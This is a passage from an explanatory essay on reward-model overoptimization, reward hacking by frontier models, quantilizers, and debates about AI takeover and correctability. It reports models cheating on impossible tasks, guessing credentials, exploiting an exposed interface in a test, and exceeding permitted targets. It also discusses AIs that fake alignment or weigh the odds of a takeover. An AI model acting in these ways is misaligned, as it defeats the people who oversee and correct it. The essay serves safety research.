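They also prove an upper limit for a simple model in which the true scores of answers are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. If K is the permitted KL divergence and p the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt, then

gain in true score ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

With p equal to 1 and no limit on K, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations, and a million allow 5.4. The practical advice is to let K grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of comparisons. However, in this model a comparison gives no information about answers outside the data, whereas a neural network generalizes to them, which can help or hurt. The theorem limits how much a developer can gain, but not how far the true score falls after its peak.

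The rise and fall also appears with other training methods. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that Rafailov and colleagues found a similar decline when they trained language models directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward comes from a written list of criteria. In a run on medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. In a run on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

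Retraining the proxy on fresh labels helps, but with diminishing returns. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds βd × ln k to the final gold score. Ten rounds would then add 2.3βd, and a hundred would add twice that. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wolf and colleagues also found that retraining slows overoptimization but the gains shrink with each round.

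Optimizing an imperfect proxy doesn't always make the true reward rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant can be off by any amount and still rank every answer correctly. It also cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which the true reward may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The outcome depends on how the proxy's error relates to the answers that optimization favors. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), for instance, a reward model accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies, which any language model can easily produce.

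*Better Call Reward* (2026) seems to show harm very close to the starting point. In a model trained on legal questions, accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45, at a reported KL divergence below 0.01. That figure probably isn't the divergence between whole answers, because by Pinsker's inequality, divergences that small could change accuracy by at most about 8 percentage points. It may be an average per token. Results from such a small test are also noisy. The damage by the end of training is much clearer. On 320 test questions, the trained model got 141 wrong that it had previously got right, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers had also become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

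### Closeness as an angle

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) looked for a measure of closeness that would explain when the true reward falls. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, counting later steps less. The policy's total reward is then the sum of each frequency times the matching reward. Each policy is a point, and the achievable points form a solid with flat faces. Each reward function is a direction, and maximizing it means going as far as possible in that direction within the solid. The distance between two reward functions is the angle between their directions, after removing any part of the reward that no policy can affect. If the angle is zero, the two functions rank all policies identically.

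A flat example shows why the true reward can rise and then fall. Let x and y be how much more often than at the start an AI does two different things. The true reward is x, the proxy is x + y, and the angle between them is 45°. The AI can reach any point where

2x + y ≤ 3 and y ≤ 2

Starting from (0, 0), the fastest way to raise the proxy is to increase x and y equally, which brings the AI to the boundary at (1, 1). After that, it can raise the proxy only by moving along the boundary, losing one unit of x for every two units of y it gains, until it stops at (0.5, 2). The proxy goes from 0 to 2 to 2.5, while the true reward goes from 0 to 1 to 0.5. Until the AI reached a constraint, optimizing any proxy at an angle of less than 90° to the true reward would have increased the true reward.

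Karwowski and colleagues measured how often optimizing a proxy makes the true reward fall. They generated small worlds such as grids, cliffs and trees, and made proxies by blending the true reward with a second random reward. The true reward fell at some stage in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. In the other cases it may still have ended well below the best achievable level, even though it never fell. Random blends are also not much like learned reward models, so the 19.3% is not an estimate of the risk in practice.

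They also derive a rule for when to stop. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, the AI should stop as soon as

(gain in proxy reward)/(distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy's reward vector)

In the flat example the right-hand side is 1. The AI gains about 1.41 per unit of distance on the way to (1, 1) but only 0.45 along the boundary, so the rule stops it at the corner, where the true reward is highest along its path. But a true reward of y would also be at 45° to the proxy, and stopping at the corner would then give up half of the possible reward. In the experiments the rule prevented every fall in the true reward, but it gave up an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the environment. If the developer's θ is too small, the true reward can fall as far as it would without the rule.

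This paper prompted Wentworth's objection about generalization. The author who replied conceded that the angle gives every state and action equal weight, while any actual policy encounters only a few of them. Two reward functions that look close under one policy may therefore be far apart when measured by the angle, he said. He thought the results were mainly useful for training methods that keep estimating the distance as the proxy improves, and admitted that many of the required numbers are hard to approximate.

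A small angle doesn't guarantee a good outcome either, because the angle is also a kind of average. In the earlier example with a million options, where the proxy is right about all but the worst one, the angle between proxy and true utility is only 0.4°, yet fully maximizing the proxy produces a true utility of zero. The stopping rule works well here if the developer knows the angle. It halts with about 33,000 options left and an expected true utility of 0.99. But a developer who estimated the angle from 10,000 random options would probably conclude that it was zero and never stop optimizing.

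### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

All these measures count any departure from the truth as bad. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, ask what each error does during *policy gradient* training, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models. In their simplest case, every answer has its own adjustable number, its logit, and a higher logit makes the answer more probable. Training changes the logit at the rate

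(probability of the answer) × (its proxy reward − the average proxy reward)

An answer therefore gains ground if its reward is above average, and gains faster if the model already gives it often. This leads to the following classification:

| Error in the proxy reward | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| A bad answer scores higher than the best one | Harmful: the model may learn the bad answer |
| A bad answer scores above average but below the best, and the model gives it more often than the best | Harmful: training may get stuck on it |
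| An answer has the wrong score, but the score is below average | Benign, unless it is the best answer |
| An answer has the wrong score, but the model hardly ever gives it | Benign for a limited time |
| A mediocre answer scores too low, and the model gives it more often than the best | Beneficial: the model avoids getting stuck on it |

In the beneficial case, an error in the proxy helps training reach the best answer sooner. Suppose the best answer is worth 1 and has a probability of 0.001, a mediocre one is worth 0.8 and has a probability of 0.1, and all others are worth −1. The average reward is then −0.82. The mediocre answer's logit grows at a rate of 0.16 and the best answer's at 0.0018, almost ninety times more slowly. The model comes to give the mediocre answer nearly all the time, and training then hardly changes it. If the proxy wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1, training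 moves directly toward the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

The same thing can happen with partial credit. They trained a language model on requests with two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. When one constraint was much easier to meet at first, giving half the reward for each constraint met could lead the model to learn only the easy one. Rewarding only responses that met both could teach it both.

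For the fragility argument, the important result is about errors on improbable answers. Suppose that the proxy is wrong only on a set of answers Z, by at most Δ, and that B is the largest size of the feature vectors that the model uses to represent answers. Training on the proxy and training on the truth then give models whose probabilities for any set of answers differ by at most ε up to time T, provided that

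starting probability of Z ≤ 2ε/(Δ × e^(10B²T))

The exponential makes this guarantee hold for only a very short time. With B and Δ equal to 1 and ε equal to 0.01, the starting probability of Z must be below about one in a million for T = 1 and one in 24 billion for T = 2. In the example above, the mediocre answer's odds rise by only about a fifth in the first unit of time, so training has barely begun when the guarantee ends. This limits how far critics could use the result to argue that strange, rare errors do little harm in practice because policy gradient mostly reinforces what a model already does.

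The actual protection may last much longer. If answers share no features, the probability of a one-in-a-million answer grows so slowly at first that the answer takes hundreds of thousands of time units to become common. But language models do share features between answers, so a strange answer can become more likely because it resembles others that training rewards. The exponential in the theorem has to allow for this.

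### How well accuracy predicts the result

Developers usually judge a reward model by its *ranking accuracy*, the share of test cases in which it scores the preferred answer highest. Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, treating the scores of another reward model, ArmoRM, as correct. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement it produced was below 0.4 for every language model, and negative in some settings.

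They tried to improve the measure by ignoring ranking errors that their theory classed as probably harmless. Ignoring errors where all the rejected answers scored below the language model's average usually improved the predictions, but the correlations stayed below 0.4. Giving less weight to improbable answers did not consistently help. So errors on rare answers were probably not the main reason accuracy predicted so poorly, at least in these fairly short training runs on small models.

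*RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, reports a similar result. Its scores helped identify poor reward models, but all those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 led to about equally good language models. The language models did significantly worse if the reward model was built on a different base model from theirs or had learned from different prompts. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) offers a likely reason. During training, a reward model scores only the answers that the current language model produces, so its accuracy on a benchmark's answers may be misleading. Shang and colleagues also found that accuracy on RewardBench 2 was much less predictive than accuracy on examples from the training set.

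This seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that held-out accuracy gave some indication of robustness, but their proxies shared an architecture and a data source, and differed only in size and number of comparisons. Among models that similar, a lower average error probably means fewer errors of every kind. The 13 reward models had different origins, so two of them could be equally accurate and still make quite different mistakes.

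Another option is to measure closeness over the situations and actions that the trained policy produces. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) does this by defining misalignment as the average absolute error over them. A developer can't calculate this error without knowing the true reward, so Singha's method discounts rewards where several value estimates disagree or where simulated human raters do. This reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% in small grid worlds. The method assumes that large errors come with visible disagreement, but if every estimate leaves out the same value, the omission produces no disagreement.

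### Cheating by frontier models

AI companies use "reward hacking" loosely for any way of earning a reward without doing the task as intended, such as special-casing a test instead of fixing the program. Their reports from 2026 mostly show lower rates than before. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives these rates on tasks with no honest solution:

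| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding problems | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with a prompt against hacking | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Impossible computer-use tasks | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| The same, with a prompt against hacking | 31.6% | 3.8% |

OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its public release, and the later GPT-6 Astra never did. One critic doubted that OpenAI could have fixed the underlying problem so fast, since the models were released less than two months apart and were probably trained in similar ways.

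Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that Mythos 5.1 successfully cheated in its training environments at or near the lowest rate of any recent model. It also reports that some environments for practicing computer use accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login credentials, and that related cheating then appeared in environments that were not part of the training. Anthropic checked all of its computer-use environments and removed the faulty ones from later training runs.

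These improvements are hard to attribute to better average accuracy. The rates come from different tests, and the companies changed much else between models. The repair Anthropic describes removed particular mistakes that its model had already found and exploited, which is different from lowering the error on typical tasks. Anthropic has also written that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance, and that it has renewed its efforts to fix environments that encourage bad behavior. If greater accuracy on ordinary tasks were solving the problem by itself, reducing reward hacking should be getting easier.

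### From reward models to an AI's own values

A reward model is separate from the values of the AI it helps train. Developers can discard it after training, and the remaining language model may not value what the reward model scored. The experiments are evidence about an AI's values only to the extent that the AI's own judgments of outcomes go wrong in similar ways. Some similarity is likely, because the reward model and the AI's judgments are both learned from limited examples and may have to cover outcomes unlike any of those examples. I expect the weak link between ordinary accuracy and performance under optimization to carry over to the AI's judgments.

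The fitted curves are much less likely to generalize. Most of the proxies were smaller than the reward model treated as ground truth, and they stayed fixed while the language model changed. An AI judging its own plans could use everything it knows, which might make its judgments more robust. But even picking the best of 60,000 answers is a weak search compared with the one in the fragility argument. Gao and colleagues warn that their trends may break down once an AI is capable enough to manipulate the proxy on purpose.

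The experiments also provide little evidence about how much value would be lost. Worse answers to medical or legal questions are far from a future worth almost nothing, but a test of written answers could not produce such a future. Another limitation is that the gold model is itself a learned network and may share some of the proxies' mistakes. Gao and colleagues point out that their setup omits the gap between the labels people give and what those people really want.

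Shang and colleagues' protection against errors on improbable answers would carry over least. It exists because policy gradient reinforces an answer in proportion to how often the model already gives it. If an AI instead compares plans and carries out the one it rates highest, how likely it was to think of that plan makes no difference, as long as the plan comes up at all.

The credential-guessing case is closer to the question of values because it concerns what the trained model went on to do. Rewards for the wrong behavior in some environments changed the model's behavior in others, where nobody had rewarded it. A developer who averaged the reward error over all training environments could have found a small average error and missed this change.

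## How hard a powerful AI would search, and whether it could be corrected

People who accept the same theorems and experiments can still disagree about fragility, because they disagree widely about how hard a powerful AI would search. A small average error may be good enough for an AI that stays near familiar situations, but not for one that searches through every future it could bring about.

### Why pessimists expect extreme search

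Pessimists think that a highly capable AI that wants anything at all will search extremely hard for ways to get it. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky illustrates this with a security test of o1, a model that OpenAI released that year. o1 had to break into a program and retrieve a secret string of text, but the program had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a control interface that the testers had left open by mistake, and used it to launch a new copy of the program that printed the string.

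OpenAI trained o1 by rewarding chains of reasoning that ended in correct answers. Yudkowsky argues that this taught it to notice errors, back up and look for other routes, and that harder problems require more of this. The chess program Stockfish likewise fights for every pawn, although it has no feelings about pawns, because that is part of being good at winning. An AI that gave up easily would earn less money, so companies would replace it with one that persisted.

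The argument that a persistent AI would use up the Solar System also requires it to have a goal without limits. If training produces a jumble of a hundred goals, Yudkowsky expects at least one to have no limit in space, time or effort, since adding such limits makes a goal more complicated. An AI with even one unlimited goal could always do slightly better with a little more energy. The Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light, but an AI that collected the rest would have no reason to spare Earth's share unless it cared about something here.

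The o1 case supports the first step better than the second. The model found a route that its testers had not foreseen, and a proxy is most likely to be wrong about such routes. But its goal was to find a short string of text, and once it had done that, more energy would not have improved the result.

Carlsmith doubts that a very capable AI must optimize this way. In the standard image, an AI that fills the universe with paperclips cares only about outcomes, values twice the resources twice as much, and cares about all future time. A very capable AI might have none of these traits. Carlsmith also notes that companies want AIs that can plan years ahead, but have no obvious reason to want one that plans for all future galaxies. An AI might also pursue a long-term result only because someone told it to, while other copies followed other instructions.

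Yudkowsky has long argued that an agent that doesn't maximize a consistent utility function will fall for a series of trades that leaves it worse off. Carlsmith replies that an agent can refuse to lie now, even if this means it will tell five lies later, and still have consistent preferences at every moment, although its choices over time don't fit a single utility function. He also thinks that an occasional bad trade may do little harm, since charisma and energy seem to matter more to people's success than immunity to clever trades. These doubts weaken the claim that ability alone produces a maximizer. They weaken the commercial argument less, and Carlsmith concedes that people will want some AIs that pursue long-term outcomes tenaciously.

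### A slightly wrong idea of honesty

How much search an AI must do to cause damage depends on how wrong its values are. Even an AI that optimizes only weakly for paperclips produces almost nothing that people value. Carlsmith also considers an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly wrong concepts of all three. He finds it much less clear how much optimization, and in what settings, would make this AI behave very differently from one with the right concepts.

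A small example suggests part of an answer. Suppose the AI counts a reply as honest if every sentence is literally true, so it overlooks replies that mislead by leaving something out. One in 10,000 of its drafts misleads in this way. Its concept of helpfulness is slightly wrong too, because it equates helpfulness with a high rating from the user. The AI writes some drafts, discards any it considers dishonest, and sends the one it expects the user to rate highest. The table gives the chance that it sends a misleading reply.

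| Drafts | Misleading drafts get the highest ratings | Misleading drafts get the same ratings as others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 0.01% |

The concept of honesty is equally wrong in both columns. In the second, a longer search does no harm because the AI isn't selecting for anything connected with the error. So the amount of optimization that the AI can safely apply depends on whether the gaps in one of its concepts line up with what another one favors. Here they plausibly would, since a reply that leaves out bad news is often more pleasant to read. An odd verdict on whether a metaphor counts as a lie probably has no such connection. (Policy gradient training might also delay the problem, because it barely reinforces replies that a model almost never gives.)

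The setting also matters. A user who gets a misleading answer can ask again, but an AI that runs a company for ten years could use literally true statements to deceive its investors and regulators.

Carlsmith draws an analogy with two honest people, Bob and Sally, who agree about honesty in everyday life but would disagree about some bizarre cases. If you trust Sally to be honest in an unusual situation, the slight difference between their concepts gives you little reason to expect Bob to lie in it. That seems right about Bob, who doesn't compare 100,000 possible statements before speaking. For an AI that does, Carlsmith worries that when a constraint rules out one plan, the AI will choose the most similar plan that is still allowed, called the *nearest unblocked neighbor*. It is also hard to give a constraint the right weight. If the weight is too low, the AI will break the constraint when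 the stakes are high, and if it is too high, the AI may become too cautious to be useful.

### Margins that shrink as ability grows

The same proxy can be safe for a weak AI and harmful for a stronger one. In an example from a comment on the essay *All I know is Goodhart*, true utility is x + 2y, but the proxy counts only x because y has always been 10 and nobody has noticed that it matters. x and y draw on the same resources, so x + y can't exceed 20.

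At the start x is 2, and true utility is 22. An AI that can raise x to 10 using idle resources raises true utility to 30. A more capable AI also takes resources from y, until x is 20 and y is 0, and true utility falls to 20. The commenter adds that someone who knew these formulas still wouldn't know when to stop. The harm would have started at once if no resources had been idle, and never if resources had been unlimited.

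So a proxy has to be more accurate to be good enough for a more capable AI. How much more accurate depends on the errors. In the worst case, if an AI becomes able to make rare outcomes 100 times as likely as before, its proxy's average error must fall to a hundredth of what it was for the AI to stay equally safe.

This does not imply eventual disaster, because AIs may also get better at learning what people value. The outcome then depends on whether the proxy's error falls faster than the margin does. Some pessimists reply that this can go wrong in more ways than it can go right, but we can infer little from the number of ways without some idea of how likely each one is.

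A proxy also stays safe in some domains, however capable the AI becomes. In the Atari game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The score is an imperfect proxy for playing well. Bricks at the back are worth more, so an AI trained to maximize the score will favor them even if a person would rather finish the round quickly. Superhuman play leads to nothing worse, because the only way to score is to hit bricks.

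Restricting an AI to a small domain does not by itself make it safe. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, cites an AI that learned to maximize its score in the racing game Coastrunners by going round in a small circle and never finishing the race. Breakout is safe because it contains no bad outcome with a high score. Developers could try to restrict other AIs to domains like that, but people want AIs to do many things that require much more freedom to act.

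### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed limiting the search itself. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes Taylor's quantilizer, which ranks the actions in a reference distribution by proxy score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. That distribution might weight actions by how likely a person is to take them.

Actions in the top fraction become 1/q times as likely as before, and all others become impossible. So if c(x) is the amount by which the proxy overrates action x, and c is never negative, then

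average c under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × average c under the reference distribution

With q = 0.01, the average hidden harm is at most 100 times what it would be if the AI imitated people. A disaster that people cause once in a million actions happens at most once in 10,000 of the AI's actions. In the earlier example with a million options, where the proxy gives the worst option the top score, the quantilizer picks at random from the top 10,000. It chooses the worst option once in 10,000 tries on average, so its expected true utility is about 0.995, compared with 0 for a full maximizer.

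In that example the AI gives up almost nothing, because thousands of options are nearly as good as the best. It gives up more if proxy scores follow a normal distribution, where the top 1% are on average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean and the best of a million is about 4.9 above it. The loss is far greater on problems that people hardly ever solve. If a person would think of a certain cure once in a billion attempts, a 0.01-quantilizer finds it at most once in ten million, because the rule that keeps rare accidents unlikely also applies to rare successes.

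A smaller q raises the expected score but weakens the guarantee. The table assumes that scores are normally distributed and that the hidden cost averages 0.01 under the reference distribution. Scores and costs are both measured in standard deviations of the score.

| q | Average proxy score | Largest possible average hidden cost | Guaranteed average true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
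| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.1 | 1.65 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 10 | −6.63 |

Taylor proved that no other strategy offers a higher expected score for the same limit on hidden harm. But the guarantee assumes that the proxy never scores an action below its true value. If some actions have hidden benefits of up to b, those benefits can offset severe hidden harms in the average over the reference distribution. The quantilizer may then pick the harmful actions and miss the beneficial ones. Carey shows that the guaranteed performance falls by b × (1/q − 1), which is 99b for q = 0.01.

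If hidden harms and benefits are both unlimited, only exact imitation has any guarantee. *When to use quantilization* considers this assumption appropriate for a fully autonomous AI, whose actions could have enormous effects in either direction. Quantilizers therefore suit tasks where doing somewhat better than a person is enough and the main worry is hidden damage.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed proxies. A car that had to reach a finish line got proxy reward for being far to the right, a hopping robot got it for leaning forward, and a pinball player could score forever by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In all three tasks, the quantilizers achieved more true reward than an AI that maximized the proxy. They did much better than plain imitation in the hopping task, with q at 0.01, but somewhat worse in the other two. Only pinball met the conditions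 of the guarantee. A shortage of data may partly explain the weaker results, since the top tenth of the 380 recorded pinball games is only 38 games.

Repeated choices also weaken the guarantee, because the factors multiply, as they do for coverage. Over ten choices, a 0.01-quantilizer can make a particular sequence 10^20 times as likely as it is under the reference distribution.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that any form of mild optimization would last in a very capable AI. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine a lazy person who can create a hard-working servant. Laziness gives that person a reason to do it, and a lazy AI might build a maximizer for the same reason. They also think that pushing the world in some direction is a simpler and more stable way for a mind to plan than pushing only a little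 and never building anything that pushes harder.

MIRI's answer for quantilizers was that they would avoid building a maximizer, because that would be a bizarre action under the reference distribution. More exactly, a 0.01-quantilizer would build one at most 100 times as often as the people it learned from. This limit is less reassuring if those people are AI researchers than if they are accountants, because many AI researchers work on building more capable AIs.

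### AIs that want little

An AI might search hard and still leave people alone if a small amount of resources satisfied it. Suppose an AI values a future run by people at 0.99, a future after its successful takeover at 1, and a failed attempt at 0. It gains by attempting a takeover only if its chance of success is above 99%. If it values the future run by people at 0.01, a chance above 1% is enough.

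Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* recommends that developers give AIs what they want when it is easy to provide, even if nobody intended them to want it. It compares these preferences to hunger. Almost anyone would lie or steal if it were the only way to eat, but hunger causes little trouble among people who have enough food. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill made the related proposals of training AIs to be very averse to risk, paying them for their work, and creating institutions that let people make credible contracts with them. A risk-averse AI would prefer a modest but certain payment to a gamble on controlling everything.

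Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* that if even one of an AI's goals is insatiable, its goals as a whole are too. People want only so much oxygen, but they still want more of other things. Even an AI that only wanted one car to be red could use unlimited resources to make sure of the color and to guard the car against anyone who might paint it blue. The AI might also see people as a threat, because they could build a rival AI.

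The reply shows that an AI would probably always have some use for more resources, but not that it would try to seize them. If the insatiable goal accounts for only the last 1% of what the AI wants, the calculation above still applies, and a 2% risk of failure is enough to deter the AI. Carlsmith similarly objects that Yudkowsky and Soares treat a takeover as having practically no downside for the AI. But he agrees that once a takeover is nearly certain to succeed, even a small gain could motivate the AI to attempt it. Easily satisfied values therefore help most while people can still stop the AI.

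### Concern for others and a balance of power

An AI with the wrong values could also still care a little about how things go by other people's standards. If it controlled the Sun's whole output and used a billionth of it to help free people get what they want, that share would be more than enough to leave the Earth its sunlight.

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that partly human values are not the same as fully human values with a low weight. The AI might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity, or it might preserve people only after editing them to suit its other preferences. They add that confining people to a billionth of the universe would be a tragedy on a cosmic scale. Granting a wish for human extinction would mean misunderstanding what people want, which is unlikely for an AI that had learned a lot about people.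 The example of the edited people is harder to dismiss, because the AI could understand what people want and still let its other preferences override that.

Many people also expect fragility to matter less if power remains divided among many agents. Carlsmith reports this intuition but has not found a strong argument for it. If one AI wants paperclips, another wants staples and a third wants thumbtacks, dividing the universe among them still produces nothing that people value. The AIs might also negotiate a combined set of goals and act as one agent.

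A balance of power helps more if people hold some of the power. If they keep a tenth of all resources, and value grows in proportion to resources, they can secure about a tenth of the possible value, as long as the AIs don't fill the rest with something horrible. The AIs might join forces and take that tenth as well, as pessimists would expect, but a hundred AIs would have to share the gains, so each would have much less reason to run the risk.

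### Correcting the AI in time

Grace's 2019 essay treats the problem as a race between AIs' growing influence and people's ability to correct the AIs' values. The world already contains many forces with somewhat wrong aims, such as companies and political movements, and laws and social pressures push back against them. If AIs gain influence gradually, Grace doesn't find it obvious that imperfect ones would be worse than these existing forces.

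The faster AIs take over important decisions, the less time people have to correct the AIs' values first. To use invented numbers, suppose AIs make 1% of important decisions today, and people halve the error in the AIs' values every two years. If the AIs' share of decisions doubles every year, it reaches 100% in a little under seven years, and by then the error has fallen by about 90%. If the share doubles every month, it reaches 100% in less than seven months, and the error has fallen by less than a fifth.

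Pessimists expect the fast case, or one where correction stops working. People can push back against companies and governments because none of them is more powerful than all the others combined, but an advanced AI might be. An AI that only pretended to share its trainers' values would also show them no errors to correct.

Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, suggested in the comments on Grace's essay that people could still correct an AI whose abilities grew very fast if it understood and respected their desire for control. Such an AI would presumably ask permission before doing anything crazy and irreversible. People could then tolerate some error in its other values, because they could refuse its worst ideas and change its course later.

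This proposal tolerates some kinds of error. An AI whose idea of "irreversible" is too broad will ask unnecessary questions, which wastes time but does little damage, so developers can make it ask whenever it is in doubt. The dangerous errors are cases where it should ask but doesn't, and an AI with another goal will tend to find such cases if asking gets in the way of that goal.

Yudkowsky and Soares also think that a willingness to accept correction impairs an AI's ability to steer the world, and they expect it to be hard to maintain as the AI becomes more capable. Carlsmith takes this worry seriously but places his hopes in AIs of intermediate ability. If those follow instructions about as reliably as existing chatbots, most copies would still be available to help when a few misbehaved on strange inputs, and they could also help with alignment research. He is more optimistic than Yudkowsky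 and Soares that AIs smarter than humans would reject chances to seize power, but he shares their alarm at having to rely on those AIs to do so.

Asking permission also requires people who can judge the request if it is to help. Few people could find the flaw in a ten-year plan from an AI much more capable than they are. If the AI looks for the plan that people are most likely to approve, their approval becomes another proxy.
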